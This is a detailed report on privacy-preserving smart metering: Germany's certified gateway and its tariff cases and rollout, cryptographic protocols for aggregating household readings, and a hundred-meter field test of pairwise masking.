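The main argument for a simple meter is that it leaves less for people to trust. Microsoft's *Privacy technology options for smart metering* (2016) presents this partly as a way to save money. Since anyone can detect a forged calculation, equipment that only calculates doesn't need to be certified to the same standard as the part that signs the readings. The signed readings are also useful evidence when a customer and a supplier disagree about a bill.

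In Eccles and Halak's simple protocol, the household has no protection against a supplier that overcharges. In their three-party protocol, the household holds signed readings it can use to contest the bill. Neither protocol protects the household against malicious software inside the meter.

A simple meter also needs no changes when the tariff changes, whereas a meter that calculates bills must contain the rules of every tariff. A new type of tariff therefore requires a software update and probably another inspection, unless the manufacturer builds the meter to run whatever program the supplier sends. The OWASP slides advise against putting downloaded code or general-purpose interpreters on such devices.

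The argument for calculating the bill inside the meter is that everyone already trusts the meter to measure correctly. Eccles and Halak assume a tamper-resistant meter in both protocols, and multiplying readings by prices is a small addition. Households don't have to buy a second device, keep it running or trust it with their data. The supplier receives a short message and checks a signature, a process its staff can understand without knowing about cryptographic commitments.

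A trusted device is also good at complicated tariffs, because it only has to look up the rate and multiply, whereas Rial and Danezis's general version needs a zero-knowledge proof for every reading. Similarly, a metering circuit on an AI chip could either just sign its counts or also calculate something from them.

### Germany's certified gateway

Germany chose a trusted device that is separate from the meter. A German smart metering system consists of an electronic meter and a *gateway*, a certified device that connects meters to the outside world and controls which data leave the building. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) writes the technical rules.

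BSI's brochure *Smart-Meter-Gateway* describes a gateway that connects three networks and keeps them apart. The first links it to the meters. The second serves the home, where residents can look up their data and connect equipment such as heat pumps and solar panels. The third links it to the supplier, the network operator and the *gateway administrator*, a company that configures the gateway and keeps it secure. The gateway signs data and encrypts them for the final recipient. It also records every transmission in a log that the customer can read. A technician repairing the device has no access to the readings.

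Nobody outside can open a connection to the gateway. If the administrator needs to reach the gateway unexpectedly, the administrator sends a signed wake-up message. Under the first version of the technical guideline, published by BSI (2013), the gateway ignores the message if its timestamp is more than 30 seconds off. If the message is valid, the gateway opens a connection to an address already stored in its memory, so a forged message could not redirect the data.

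The guideline also limits the clock's error, since a wrong clock would put electricity into the wrong price band. The error must stay below 3% of the shortest measuring period used for billing, or 9 seconds for a five-minute period.

The security requirements are in a *protection profile*, which lists threats and minimum safeguards under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products. The profile covers attackers with physical access, who might alter billing data, change the clock, spy on consumption or replace the gateway's software. It also covers attackers on the outside network, whom the BSI considers more dangerous because they could attack many gateways at once. Evaluators examine both the device and how the manufacturer develops, produces and delivers it. A certificate lasts up to eight years if the gateway passes a reassessment every two years.

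The gateway is a much larger trusted component than a meter that only signs commitments. It includes firewalls, encrypted connections, user accounts, tariff rules and a separately certified security module for the keys. But it does more than billing, and a country that wanted to control heat pumps and solar panels remotely would need much of this equipment anyway.

### Which calculations stay in the home

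The BSI's guideline defines a set of *tariff cases*, abbreviated TAF in German. Each one fixes what the gateway records and what it sends out:

| Case | What the gateway does | What authorised companies receive |
|---|---|---|
| TAF1 | Reads the meter at the end of the billing period | One total |
| TAF2 | Sorts consumption by time of use | A total for each time band |
| TAF3 | Sorts consumption by load, for example above and below 5 kW | A total for each load band and a list of the switching times |
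| TAF4 | Tracks quotas, such as the first 100 kWh | The final meter reading and the times when quotas ran out |
| TAF5 | Changes the rate after an event, such as an outside signal | A total for each rate and, if needed, the switching times |
| TAF6 | Stores daily readings for six weeks | A daily reading, only in justified exceptional cases |
| TAF7 | Records the meter at every interval | The full series of readings |
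| TAF8 | Finds the highest and lowest average loads | Those extreme values |

For TAF2, BSI (2019), a correction to the guideline, describes how the gateway assigns electricity to different registers according to the time. The gateway doesn't calculate an amount of money, and the supplier can charge a different price for each register. The supplier can therefore change its prices without changing the gateway, but it learns more than it would from a private billing protocol. In the earlier example with readings of 2, 5 and 1, the gateway would report 5 units at the high price and 3 at the low price, while the protocol would reveal only the bill of 180. The difference matters less in practice, because each register covers hundreds of intervals a month.

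The switching times are more revealing. Under TAF3, companies can receive a list of the times when a household's load crossed a threshold. With the 5 kW limit in the guideline's example, the list might show when somebody charged an electric car. For TAF4, the BSI removes the meter readings from the list, but a company that knows the quotas can work out the readings from the times. In the guideline's example, the household used up its first 100 kWh at 12:30 on 20 January and the next 50 kWh at 11:15 on 31 January. Rial and Danezis's general version would hide all of this.

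TAF7 gives the supplier the full load profile so that the supplier can calculate the bill itself. This is the obvious choice when the price changes every hour or quarter-hour, because a few registers can't represent hundreds of different prices. Privacy then depends on rules about who may receive the readings and what they may do with them. The gateway therefore protects households less under detailed tariffs, which are a main reason for installing smart meters, than under simple ones. The fast version of the private billing protocol handles hourly or quarter-hourly prices easily and reveals only one number.

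Network operators also need data about the state of the grid, such as voltage and frequency, and the guideline provides pseudonyms for these data. The gateway replaces its own identifier and the meter's with a pseudonym, encrypts the data for the network operator, signs the package and sends it to the administrator. The administrator checks and removes the signature, then forwards the package to the network operator. The administrator knows where the data came from but can't read them, while the network operator decrypts them and sees only the pseudonym.

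BSI describes tracing the customer as "considerably harder", but the two companies could still link the data to a home if they cooperated. A pseudonym that stays the same also lets the recipient build a long record of one connection. Customers may not notice this flow of data. German law requires a form that tells them which values the gateway sends to whom, but the utility Likra's version, *Formblatt für die Datenkommunikation mit einem Smart-Meter-Gateway zwischen den Beteiligten* (2025), omits grid-state data from its table because they travel by a different technical route.

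### Certification, law and rollout

By 2020, seven years after the first guideline, three manufacturers had certified gateways, the first being PPC. BET's *Startschuss für das neue Messwesen*, a consultancy's account of the launch, lists only four supported tariff cases (TAF1, TAF2, TAF6 and TAF7). The gateways could calculate a simple tariff locally or send out a household's full load profile, but they did not support load-based, quota-based or event-based tariffs.

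Adding functions required recertification. All three manufacturers were seeking new certificates for TAF9, TAF10 and TAF14, which cover electricity fed into the grid, the state of the grid and more detailed data. The BSI's web page for *Technical Guideline TR-03109-1* lists a correction to the protection profile that these three cases needed. Germany's experience therefore supports the warning that a device that calculates tariffs is slow to change. The BSI has since built a partly automated test environment to speed up recertification.

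In March 2021, the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia suspended the BSI's order making installation of the gateway compulsory, because the certified devices did not meet the metering law's interoperability requirements. Parliament amended the law that year, and a further reform meant to restart the rollout took effect on 27 May 2023. The BSI now adds interoperability requirements in stages and tests them in practice before refining them.

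Cost was another obstacle. The law caps what metering operators, the companies that install and run the devices, may charge. VDA's *Smart Meter Roll Out*, a position paper by the German car industry's association, accepts the operators' complaint that installation was unprofitable under the old caps. A law on peaks in solar generation has since let operators charge households somewhat more.

The law required operators to equip 20% of certain connections by the end of 2025. This quota covers customers who use between 6,000 and 100,000 kWh a year and those with controllable equipment such as heat pumps, according to the *Smart Meter Rollout Faktenpapier* from BDEW, the energy industry's association. Many ordinary households use less than 6,000 kWh and don't count towards it.

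The country as a whole narrowly reached the target, at 20.2%, according to MyBusinessFuture's *Bernau Utilities Hit 20% Milestone* (2026), which attributes the figure to the federal regulator. Most operators missed it. *Smart meter rollout*, a heise news report based on the regulator's figures, puts the number that fell short at 488 of 813, or 434 if voluntary installations are also counted. Westnetz, a large operator, had equipped 34.8% of its compulsory cases, while operators with fewer than 30,000 metering points averaged 8.2%, according to MyBusinessFuture. On 27 March 2026, the regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), opened proceedings against 77 companies, starting with those that had not begun their rollout.

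The industry's own survey is more favourable. In BDEW's *Smart-Meter-Rollout* (2026), 57% of responding operators said they had reached the quota, although most of them were small companies. This is hard to reconcile with the regulator's figures, and operators that were doing well may have been more likely to answer.

An installed gateway may also not work properly. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, cites a trade journal's March report that many installed smart meters do not yet work as they should. Because the quotas count devices, they do not measure how many customers' detailed readings stay inside the gateway and how many leave it under TAF7.

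## Adding up household readings without seeing any one of them

A network operator can look for theft using only the total of the household readings. Suppose a substation meter records 10 units flowing into a street during one interval, while the household meters add up to 8. Some of the gap may be heat lost in the wires, but if it is larger than usual, somebody may be bypassing a meter. To find the house, the operator would still have to send an inspector or look at individual readings.

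*Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid* suggests that private totals could give operators better data than they would otherwise get. For example, according to Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss (2011) in *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid*, a home's meter could report electricity use by the fridge and the air conditioner separately at no extra risk if nobody can see that home's figures. The supplier could then predict how much demand it could switch off during a shortage.

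### Splitting each reading among the neighbours

Flavio Garcia and Bart Jacobs introduced private totals for electricity meters in 2010. In their protocol, each meter splits its reading into random pieces, one for every meter in the aggregation group. Take three homes with readings of 3, 5 and 2, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count:

| | Piece for home 1 | Piece for home 2 | Piece for home 3 | Sum |
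|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 40 | 25 | 38 | 103, or 3 |
| Home 2 | 61 | 20 | 24 | 105, or 5 |
| Home 3 | 11 | 77 | 14 | 102, or 2 |
| Subtotal | 12 | 22 | 76 | 110, or 10 |

Each meter keeps its own piece, encrypts each of the others for the meter that will receive it, and sends them to the substation's computer. The Paillier encryption scheme is additively homomorphic, so the substation can multiply the two ciphertexts meant for home 1 and pass on an encryption of the pieces' sum. Home 1 decrypts it to 72, adds the 40 it kept, and reports 12. The substation adds the three subtotals and gets 10. It never receives an unencrypted piece, and home 1 decrypts only the sum of its neighbours' pieces.

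Eskeland (2017) notes that the protocol takes three rounds of messages. Traffic grows with the square of the number of homes in the group. Three homes exchange 6 encrypted pieces per interval, a hundred exchange 9,900, and a thousand exchange 999,000. With a 2,048-bit key, a Paillier ciphertext is 512 bytes, so each meter in a group of 100 would send about 50 KB per interval to hide a reading that fits into 4 bytes. Each meter would also have to perform 99 public-key encryptions per interval.

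### Masks that cancel in pairs

Kursawe and colleagues avoided this traffic by having each pair of meters agree on a secret once and derive all later masks from it. Every meter $j$ has a secret number $X_j$ and publishes $g^{X_j}$. Meter $j$ raises meter $k$'s public number to the power $X_j$, and meter $k$ raises meter $j$'s to the power $X_k$, so both get $g^{X_j X_k}$. Nobody can feasibly calculate this number from the two public numbers alone. This is the *Diffie-Hellman key exchange*, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret over an open line.

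The two meters put the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, and obtain a shared key $K_{jk}$. For each interval $i$, they hash the key together with the interval's number to get a fresh mask. One of them adds the mask to its reading and the other subtracts it. With a reading of $r_j$, meter $j$ sends

$$b_j = r_j + \sum_{k \neq j} \pm H(K_{jk}, i) \bmod 2^{32}$$

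Suppose the three homes have the same readings as before. Meters 1 and 2 share the mask 17, meters 1 and 3 share 42, and meters 2 and 3 share 71. Modulo 100, they send:

| Meter | Reading | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +17 +42 | 62 |
| 2 | 5 | −17 +71 | 59 |
| 3 | 2 | −42 −71 | 89 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 210, or 10 |

The operator only has to add up the messages. Each one takes 4 bytes, the same as an unprotected reading, and the meters don't exchange messages with each other after setup. Only the setup work grows with the square of the number of meters, because every meter needs every other meter's public key. In a Python test with 100 meters by Kursawe and colleagues, deriving the shared keys took about 1.4 seconds per meter, and computing the masks for each later reading took less than a millisecond. A prototype on real meters by the manufacturer Elster took less than a second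 per reading.

Hashes take little computation, but they lack the algebraic structure that efficient zero-knowledge proofs rely on, so a customer's device could not prove that it had masked a reading correctly. The trusted meter therefore has to calculate the masks itself. Network operators may prefer this, because they want to control every component that the grid depends on and could not replace a customer's laptop if it broke.

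Even a trusted meter cannot prevent some kinds of cheating. Two customers who have tampered with their meters could shift consumption from one to the other without changing the total, which would save them money if they were on different tariffs.

### Comparing or searching for the total

Kursawe and colleagues designed versions for customers' own devices. These put the reading and the mask in an exponent, so the device can prove that the reading it used matches the one in the meter's signed commitment, as in the private billing protocol.

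All meters hash the interval's number into a public number $g_i$. Each meter sends $g_i^{r_j + x_j}$, where $r_j is its reading and $x_j$ is its mask, and the masks of all the meters add up to zero. When the operator multiplies the messages, the masks cancel and leave $g_i$ raised to the sum of the readings. Since $g_i$ changes every interval, the meters can keep the same masks without making their messages linkable across intervals.

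The operator finds the total by testing guesses, because it can't read the exponent directly. In the toy arithmetic with the prime 23, let $g_i$ be 2 and the masks 4, 3 and 4. The masks add up to 11, which counts as zero because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The three meters send $2^7$, $2^8$ and $2^6$, which leave remainders of 13, 3 and 18. The product of these remainders leaves 12. If the substation's own meter shows 11 units, the operator calculates $2^{11}$ and gets 1, which doesn't match. It then tries $2^{10}$ and gets 12, so the homes reported 10 units. If no total near the substation's figure matches, the operator has reason to suspect theft.

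The same search works when there is no substation meter to compare with, such as when a company wants the total output of solar panels in different streets. The total of 250 four-byte readings could take any of about a trillion values, but the company usually knows roughly what to expect and can try the likely ones. If the range is still too wide, the meters can report the high and low parts of each reading separately.

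The meters also need a way to obtain masks that add up to zero. In the Diffie-Hellman version, meter $j$ has a secret $X_j$ and publishes $g_i^{X_j}$ for interval $i$. It then multiplies or divides by each of the other meters' numbers, depending on their order in the group, and raises the result to the power $X_j$. This produces $g_i^{x_j}$ without any meter learning its own mask $x_j$. However, every meter needs new public numbers from all the others in every interval, so traffic again grows with the square of the group's size. Another version replaces these numbers with permanent keys, using an operation on elliptic curves called a pairing. This reduces traffic to one message per meter, but each meter has to calculate a pairing for every other member.

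### Using the same groups for other statistics

Detecting theft requires grouping meters by their wiring, whereas settlement requires a total for each supplier's customers. Putting all of a supplier's customers in one group would provide that total, but the meters would need new keys whenever somebody switched supplier.

Kursawe and colleagues therefore propose keeping the groups fixed and estimating other averages from the totals. Suppose one group has 60 homes with heat pumps and 40 without, and uses 220 units. Another has 30 with and 70 without, and uses 160. If $a$ is the average for homes with heat pumps and $b$ the average for the rest, then

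$$60a + 40b = 220 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 30a + 70b = 160$$

which gives $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. Real groups never fit so neatly, so the analyst takes many of them and finds the averages that fit best. In a simulation with a million meters in 1,000 groups, the calculation took less than a millisecond and recovered both averages with negligible error. The simulated data suited the method, since the only systematic difference between homes was the one it was looking for. In reality, homes with heat pumps may be clustered in areas that differ in other ways too.

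### When a meter fails

If the third meter in the masking example fails, the operator receives only 62 and 59, which add up to 21 modulo 100, although the two homes used 8. The error of 13 comes from the masks 42 and 71, which the third meter should have subtracted. With real 32-bit masks, the total would be a random number up to about four billion, so the operator would notice the problem but could not correct it.

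Such failures would be common even with fairly reliable meters. If each meter's message has an independent 99% chance of arriving, all the messages from a group of 100 meters arrive in only 37% of intervals.

The obvious repair is to ask the two remaining meters for the masks they shared with the missing one. The operator subtracts these masks, 42 and 71, from 121 and gets 8. This takes another round of messages, and it exposes the third home's reading if its meter was only slow. When that meter's message of 89 arrives, the operator can add 42 and 71, get 202, and see that the home consumed 2. A dishonest operator could get the same reading by pretending that the message had never arrived.

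### An authority that decrypts totals

*Fault-Tolerant Privacy-Preserving Statistics* (Jawurek and Kerschbaum, 2012) describes a protocol that doesn't need masks that cancel. Each meter encrypts its reading under the public key of a separate *key-managing authority* and sends it to the operator. The operator multiplies the ciphertexts that have arrived and adds a secret number so that the authority won't learn the total. The authority decrypts the result, adds noise and returns it. If the first two meters report readings that total 8 and the operator adds 50, the authority decrypts 58. If it then adds noise of 1 and returns 59, the operator subtracts 50 and gets 9.

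The meters only send data, and they can join or leave without other meters changing keys. The protocol tolerates any number of meter failures. However, the total is never exact, and each meter has to perform public-key encryption for every reading.

The authority must also prevent the operator from reusing readings in many sums, because the noise would protect them less each time. It stores the number of the last reading it accepted from each meter and rejects that reading and all earlier ones. The meters sign the information needed for this check, and the operator proves that its sum contains exactly the readings it lists.

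Jawurek and Kerschbaum describe the authority as untrusted for privacy, since it sees neither individual readings nor the final total. But every reading is encrypted under the authority's key, so the authority and the operator could decrypt all of them if they cooperated. Running several copies of the authority keeps the service available when one fails, but each copy can decrypt on its own, so each is another place the key could leak from.

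### Meters that cover for each other

*Privacy Friendly Aggregation of Smart Meter Readings, Even When Meters Crash* (Hoepman, 2017) describes a protocol with no central operator or authority. The meters use *Shamir secret sharing*, which hides a number as the starting point of a random curve and gives each participant one point on the curve. Participants who combine enough points can reconstruct the curve and recover the number, but fewer points reveal nothing about it.

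With three meters and one permitted failure, the curves are straight lines. Meter 1 hides its reading of 3 in the line $3 + 4x$, and meter 2 hides its 5 in $5 + 2x$. Meter 3 has crashed. Each surviving meter adds up the points it holds:

| | Point at $x = 1$, held by meter 1 | Point at $x = 2$, held by meter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Line of meter 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Line of meter 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Sum | 14 | 20 |

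The sums lie on a line that rises by 6 per step, so the line starts at 8, the correct total. The real protocol does this arithmetic modulo a prime.

Every meter sends a point to every other meter, so traffic grows quadratically with the number of meters, as it does in Garcia and Jacobs's protocol, but without the heavy encryption. This basic protocol tolerates crashes only between rounds. If a meter crashes while sending its points, some meters will have a point that others lack. Hoepman's full protocol handles this by having the meters exchange lists of what they received, which doubles the number of messages. He built no prototype and ran no simulation. The meters need secure direct links to each other, which many metering networks don't provide.

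### Passing the sum of the masks along a chain

*AggFT* (Eibl, Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Küpçü, 2021) uses a data concentrator, a device that collects readings from nearby meters. Each meter adds a random mask to its reading and sends the result to the concentrator. The meters then add up their masks by passing a running sum from one to the next. A meter that gets no acknowledgement from its neighbour skips it and tries the following one.

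Suppose the first two meters choose the masks 20 and 64 and send 23 and 69. The concentrator starts the chain with a random 50. Meter 1 adds its mask to get 70, and meter 2 adds its own to get 134, which is 34 modulo 100. Meter 2 cannot reach meter 3, so it returns the 34 to the concentrator. The concentrator subtracts 50 and, again modulo 100, gets 84, the sum of the two masks. It then subtracts 84 from 92, the sum of the two messages, and gets 8. A message from the third meter would do no harm, because its mask never entered the chain.

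The chain requires only additions and about two messages per meter, plus acknowledgements. A second mask, which each meter shares with the concentrator, stops eavesdroppers from combining messages to get a reading. If fewer than a minimum number of meters take part, the last meter in the chain withholds the sum.

Eibl and colleagues prove that every round finishes, assuming that each meter and link either works for the whole round or not at all. If a meter accepted the running sum and then lost power, the sum would be lost. Meters must also take turns, so a large group takes longer.

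### Dividing the trust among several authorities

George Danezis, Cédric Fournet and others proposed in 2013 that meters share their masks with a few authorities instead of with their neighbours. In the simplest form, a meter with a reading of 3 shares the mask 30 with one authority and 45 with another, and sends the operator 78. A second meter with a reading of 5 uses the masks 12 and 80 and sends 97. The authorities report the sums of their masks, 42 and 125. The operator adds the two messages to get 175, then subtracts both sums to get 8, the total of the two readings.

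The authorities can leave out the masks of a meter that did not report. According to Eibl and colleagues, one honest authority is enough to protect the readings, and the authorities can calculate more than sums. But if an authority goes offline, the operator cannot remove its masks.

*A Secure and Privacy-preserving Protocol for Smart Metering Operational Data Collection* (Mustafa, Cleemput and colleagues, 2018) adapts secret sharing to Britain, where the Data Communications Company (DCC) carries meter data for the whole industry. The protocol replaces the DCC with three servers run by different organisations. Each meter sends every server one Shamir share of its reading, and the servers jointly calculate a total for each supplier in each region. They need only two of the three shares, so they can still calculate the totals if one is lost.

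The most demanding of Mustafa and colleagues' three algorithms also hides which supplier a household uses. For a region with 2.2 million meters and ten suppliers, it needs about 198 million secure multiplications. They estimate from a timing test that eight parallel threads would finish in less than ten minutes, but all three servers ran on one machine, so the estimate leaves out network delays. By their formulas, the servers would exchange about 9 GB for each region in each interval, and each meter would send about 95 bytes instead of 8. A faster algorithm roughly halves the traffic between servers but lets them see how many customers each supplier has.

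The designs differ in how many parties would have to pool their information to uncover one household's reading:

| Design | Messages per interval for $n$ meters | Who could uncover a reading together |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks | $n$ | The operator and all the other meters |
| Jawurek and Kerschbaum | $n$, plus a request to the authority | The operator and the authority |
| Hoepman, with up to $t$ failures | About $n^2$, or twice that | $n - t - 1$ other meters, if $t$ fail |
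| Eibl and colleagues | About $2n$, plus acknowledgements | The concentrator and a meter's two neighbours in the chain |
| Mustafa and colleagues | $3n$, plus traffic between servers | Two of the three servers |

Pairwise masks are the most fragile design, but they also require the most parties to collude to expose a household's readings. In a large group, every fix for this fragility reduces the number of parties who would need to collude.

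### Newer protocols from machine learning

Much of the recent work on private totals comes from *federated learning*, in which many phones or organisations train a model together and a server adds up their contributions. Phones drop out constantly. *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026), a survey, describes the standard way to handle late messages, which is to use two masks.

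In the example with three meters, the third would add a private mask of 30 and send 19 instead of 89. It would also give the other meters secret shares of its private mask and of the key behind its pairwise masks. If the third meter drops out, the others help the operator rebuild its pairwise masks, 42 and 71. If its message then arrives late, the operator can recover only 32, which is the reading plus the private mask. If the third meter stays, the others help rebuild the private mask instead, and they must never help rebuild both kinds of mask for the same message.

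According to the survey, newer protocols avoid the second mask. Each participant encrypts its contribution with its own key, and the server needs the sum of the keys of the participants still online, which it can get only if a minimum number of them help. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) keeps pairwise masks and rebuilds a missing participant's masks from Shamir shares.

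A malicious server can still abuse the recovery step by listing honest participants as missing. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) limits this without adding another round of messages. In its protocol, the parties that help with decryption stop if the list of missing helpers is longer than half the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret.

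These protocols make recovery more efficient and safer, but participants still have to respond to the server after sending their data. That suits phones better than meters that only transmit. Research on meters has advanced less. For example, *RIOT-based smart metering system for privacy-preserving data aggregation using watermarking and encryption* (2025) still assumes fully trusted, tamper-proof meters.

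### What a total still reveals

All these protocols give the operator a correct total, but a total can expose a household even when the cryptography has no flaw. The simplest case is a group of two, where either household can subtract its own reading from the total to get the other's. An outsider can do nearly as well when one of the homes is empty. *Two Is Not Enough* (Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues, 2017) points out that smaller groups leak more personal data. The paper was a response to a British industry body that, according to its abstract, had concluded that two meters were sufficient. A total over a handful of AI companies would raise the same problem.

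However large the group, an operator can work out one household's usage by comparing two totals that differ only by that household. This can expose a household that refuses to take part. If the substation records 10 units and the participating homes add up to 8, the one home that opted out used about 2. Kursawe and colleagues call this perverse, since the household most concerned about privacy ends up with the least.

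Failures can also expose a single meter's reading. If a meter drops out for one interval while its neighbours' consumption stays steady, the change in the total is roughly its reading. In Hoepman's full protocol, a meter that crashes halfway through can leave the surviving meters with different totals. Two of them could then compare totals and subtract to get the crashed meter's reading. His privacy analysis covers only meters that stay online.

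Totals can reveal one home's reading even when the groups do not differ by just one member. Hoepman gives the example of three overlapping pairs. If three homes have readings of 3, 5 and 2, the first and second total 8, the second and third total 7, and the first and third total 5. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the last gives 10, which is twice the second home's reading. Designs that let the operator choose a new group for every question therefore need rules about which questions it may ask. Fixed groups avoid the problem as long as each reading enters only one total.

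An operator could also invent meters. For example, it could group one real home with 99 meters that exist only in its own computer. It knows the invented meters' readings and masks, so it can subtract them from the group's total to get the real home's consumption. The home's meter would detect only an ordinary group of 100. A minimum group size would not prevent this, because the invented meters count towards it.

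Kursawe and colleagues leave the energy industry in charge of the groups and suggest that meters keep a tamper-evident log of the members so customers can check for manipulation. They expect energy companies to be curious but unwilling to break their obligations in ways that others could prove. But a log of public keys proves little unless someone independent of the operator confirms that each key belongs to a meter in a real home. Adding noise to the total protects the household even if every other member is fake, because the guarantee does not depend on what the operator knows about the rest of the group.

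## A test on one hundred real meters

By 2013, researchers had studied most protocols for private totals only on paper or in software simulations. But Elster, the manufacturer that had built the first prototype, and the Dutch network operator Alliander tried the pairwise masks of Kursawe and colleagues on one hundred meters. Alliander paid for the project and hosted the laboratory, and Elster wrote the meters' software. Benessa Defend and Klaus Kursawe of the European Network for Cyber Security (ENCS), a non-profit whose members include network operators, reported the results in *Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid*.

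### Choosing the simplest protocol

The project started with three protocols on a single meter: the pairwise masks, the version that puts readings and masks in an exponent, and the private billing protocol. George Danezis did much of the programming. Defend and Kursawe report that all three ran efficiently, but they give no timings. Defend's slides for a later talk, *Lessons Learned from Implementing Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Smart Meters* (2015), list the three protocols as a program in Perl, a language for ordinary computers, and mention only the pairwise masks on real meters, first four and later a hundred, which makes it less clear how complete the early versions were.

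The larger test used only the pairwise masks, mainly because they were the easiest to add to an existing system. Masking does not lengthen a reading, so the meters could send masked readings in the usual message, and the head-end needed no new function to decrypt the total. Elster had to define only two new messages, both for distributing keys.

The exponent version would have needed longer messages and a search through a few hundred possible totals. But it lets a meter belong to any number of groups with only one key, whereas with pairwise masks the meter must store a key for every other member of each group.

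A protocol can fail because its messages are too long, since some power-line connections carry only a few bits per second. *Smart metering in the Netherlands*, by Van Aubel and Poll, describes a network operator in another country that was already losing a significant but tolerable share of its messages to noise on the power lines. When the operator switched on a standard authentication option, the messages became longer, and so many of them failed that it could not use the option.

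Defend and Kursawe also wanted to stop meters from communicating directly with each other, because malware could spread from one home to the next. In their test, the head-end collected every meter's public key and passed it to the rest of the group. Designs in which meters exchange secret shares or pass a running sum to their neighbours would break this rule. However, some metering networks already used meters as relays for one another, so the industry had not agreed on whether meters should communicate directly.

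They left the billing protocol out partly because fitting it into DLMS/COSEM, the widely used standard for messages between meters and head-ends, would have required major changes. They were also still working out how private billing would fit into the law and struggling to find a use for it that would persuade the industry. A large test seemed less necessary too, because each meter takes part in billing on its own.

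### The load on the meter

The meters were Elster AS300s with 72 MHz processors, and they recorded consumption every 15 minutes. The laboratory first measured the work inside a single meter:

| Task | Group of 3 | Group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Create the meter's own key pair | 125 ms | 127 ms |
| Calculate the keys shared with all other members | 361 ms | 9,100 ms |
| Mask one reading | 5 ms | 97 ms |

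Masking takes longer in a larger group because the meter calculates a separate mask for every other member, at about 2 milliseconds each. This hardly affects the processor's average load. A meter without the protocol used 30.02% of its processor's capacity, and a meter in a group of 50 used 30.11%. Masking in a group of 50 takes 97 milliseconds every 15 minutes, or about 0.01% of the time, so it explains only a small part of the 0.09-point difference. The rest may be other overhead or measurement error.

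The meter's peak workload limits the group size more than its average workload does. Every second, the meter spends 300 to 400 milliseconds on routine tasks, which leaves about 600 milliseconds for masking, enough for a group of 300 meters. If the work takes more than a second, the meter starts the next second late, and functions such as checking whether the load has crossed a threshold no longer run in real time. Defend and Kursawe suggest that spreading the masking over two seconds would allow 600 meters. The free memory could hold the public keys of 2,870 meters.

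Masking 16 readings in a group of 50 would take about a second and a half. The paper's conclusion gives about 1 millisecond for encrypting 16 readings, but its measurements show that this is the time to fetch 16 readings that the meter has already masked.

The limit in the test was much lower than 300. The head-end sent all a group's keys in a single message of 4,000 bytes, which had room for the keys of only 27 meters. The laboratory therefore used two groups of 25 to approximate a group of 50. A network operator could do the same at a large substation and add up the totals, but the smaller groups would give the homes less privacy. Splitting the key message would remove the limit, although some communication protocols make that difficult.

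The software fitted easily. It increased the size of the meter's program by about 6% and its use of working memory by about 10%.

### Reading the whole group

The laboratory then connected the meters to an ordinary commercial head-end by serial cable and timed complete operations, including communication. The results, in seconds, were:

| Task | One group of 3 | One group of 25 | Two groups of 25 | Ten groups of 10 |
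|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create key pairs | 14 | 34 | 96 | 148 |
| Collect public keys | 14 | 33 | 92 | 148 |
| Set up shared keys | 16 | 108 | 317 | 287 |
| Read six masked readings per meter | 39 | 94 | 274 | 429 |

The hundred meters formed ten groups of ten, and no group in this part of the test had more than 25 members. Setting up the keys took less time for a hundred meters than for fifty because the groups were smaller.

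Reading all hundred meters took 429 seconds (about seven minutes). Almost none of this was spent on cryptography, because the meters had already masked the readings when they recorded them. The hundred meters took about 38 milliseconds in total to fetch the readings from memory, and the head-end and serial lines accounted for the rest. Delivering 2,400 bytes of readings took about 10 megabytes of traffic. Defend and Kursawe did not time the same system with unprotected readings, but those are the same length and should take about as long. Seven minutes is acceptable for readings that cover an hour and a half.

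The cryptography may have caused more of the delay in key set-up than Defend and Kursawe suggest. Set-up took 317 seconds for fifty meters, and they attribute 308 of those seconds to the network and the head-end, after subtracting the 9 seconds that one meter needs for its calculations. But every meter has to do these calculations. If the head-end waited for each meter to finish before turning to the next, fifty meters calculating 24 keys each would take about 218 seconds, most of the total. The delay would rarely matter for a stable group, but this head-end could only set up keys for a whole group at once, so adding a single home would mean repeating the process.

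The published measurements cover only time, memory and traffic. Defend and Kursawe set out to show that the approach was reasonably robust, but none of the tests they describe removed a meter from a group, even though missing messages are the protocol's main weakness. A serial cable in a laboratory is also far more reliable than a power line or a mobile network. Hoepman notes that meters do fail in practice, and the foreign operator with noisy power lines would have lost many of its totals.

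### Fitting the protocol into the business

Even without failures, the meters have to mask the same interval at the same time. In some systems, a local event triggers a meter to send its data. A meter that misses the event makes the group's total unusable, and an event that affects only some meters can put their numbering out of sync with the rest.

Network operators would also want to put the same meter into several groups. Besides the groups for theft detection and settlement, they might need a group of homes with solar panels to forecast generation. Industry representatives had indicated in interviews that the protocol was flexible enough for their purposes, but the test software let each meter belong to only one group at a time. Additional groups would take up memory that later software updates might need.

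Operators also wanted some information that totals could not provide. Defend and Kursawe give the example of a woman with a large solar farm whose neighbour runs an equally large cannabis plantation. The electricity flows directly from one to the other without passing through the substation, so the operator would need both individual meter readings to tell that the line between them is overloaded. Detecting a short circuit in a meter also requires comparing its voltage with those of neighbouring meters.

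The industry would not give up individual readings because too many existing business processes relied on them. Defend and Kursawe concluded that the most they could realistically hope for was an optional feature that operators would use where it was suitable. But if a meter also sends individual readings on request, masking protects them only when the operator chooses not to request them. Households would still depend on rules about when the operator may do so.

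The protocol could also conflict with other ways of protecting privacy. Third parties needed a customer's informed consent to request readings, so if only a few customers in an area agreed, there might be too few homes for a meaningful group. In Germany, the masking would have to take place inside the gateway, because the gateway has to be able to read the data it passes on. That would be complicated, since one gateway may serve several meters and any change would require recertification.

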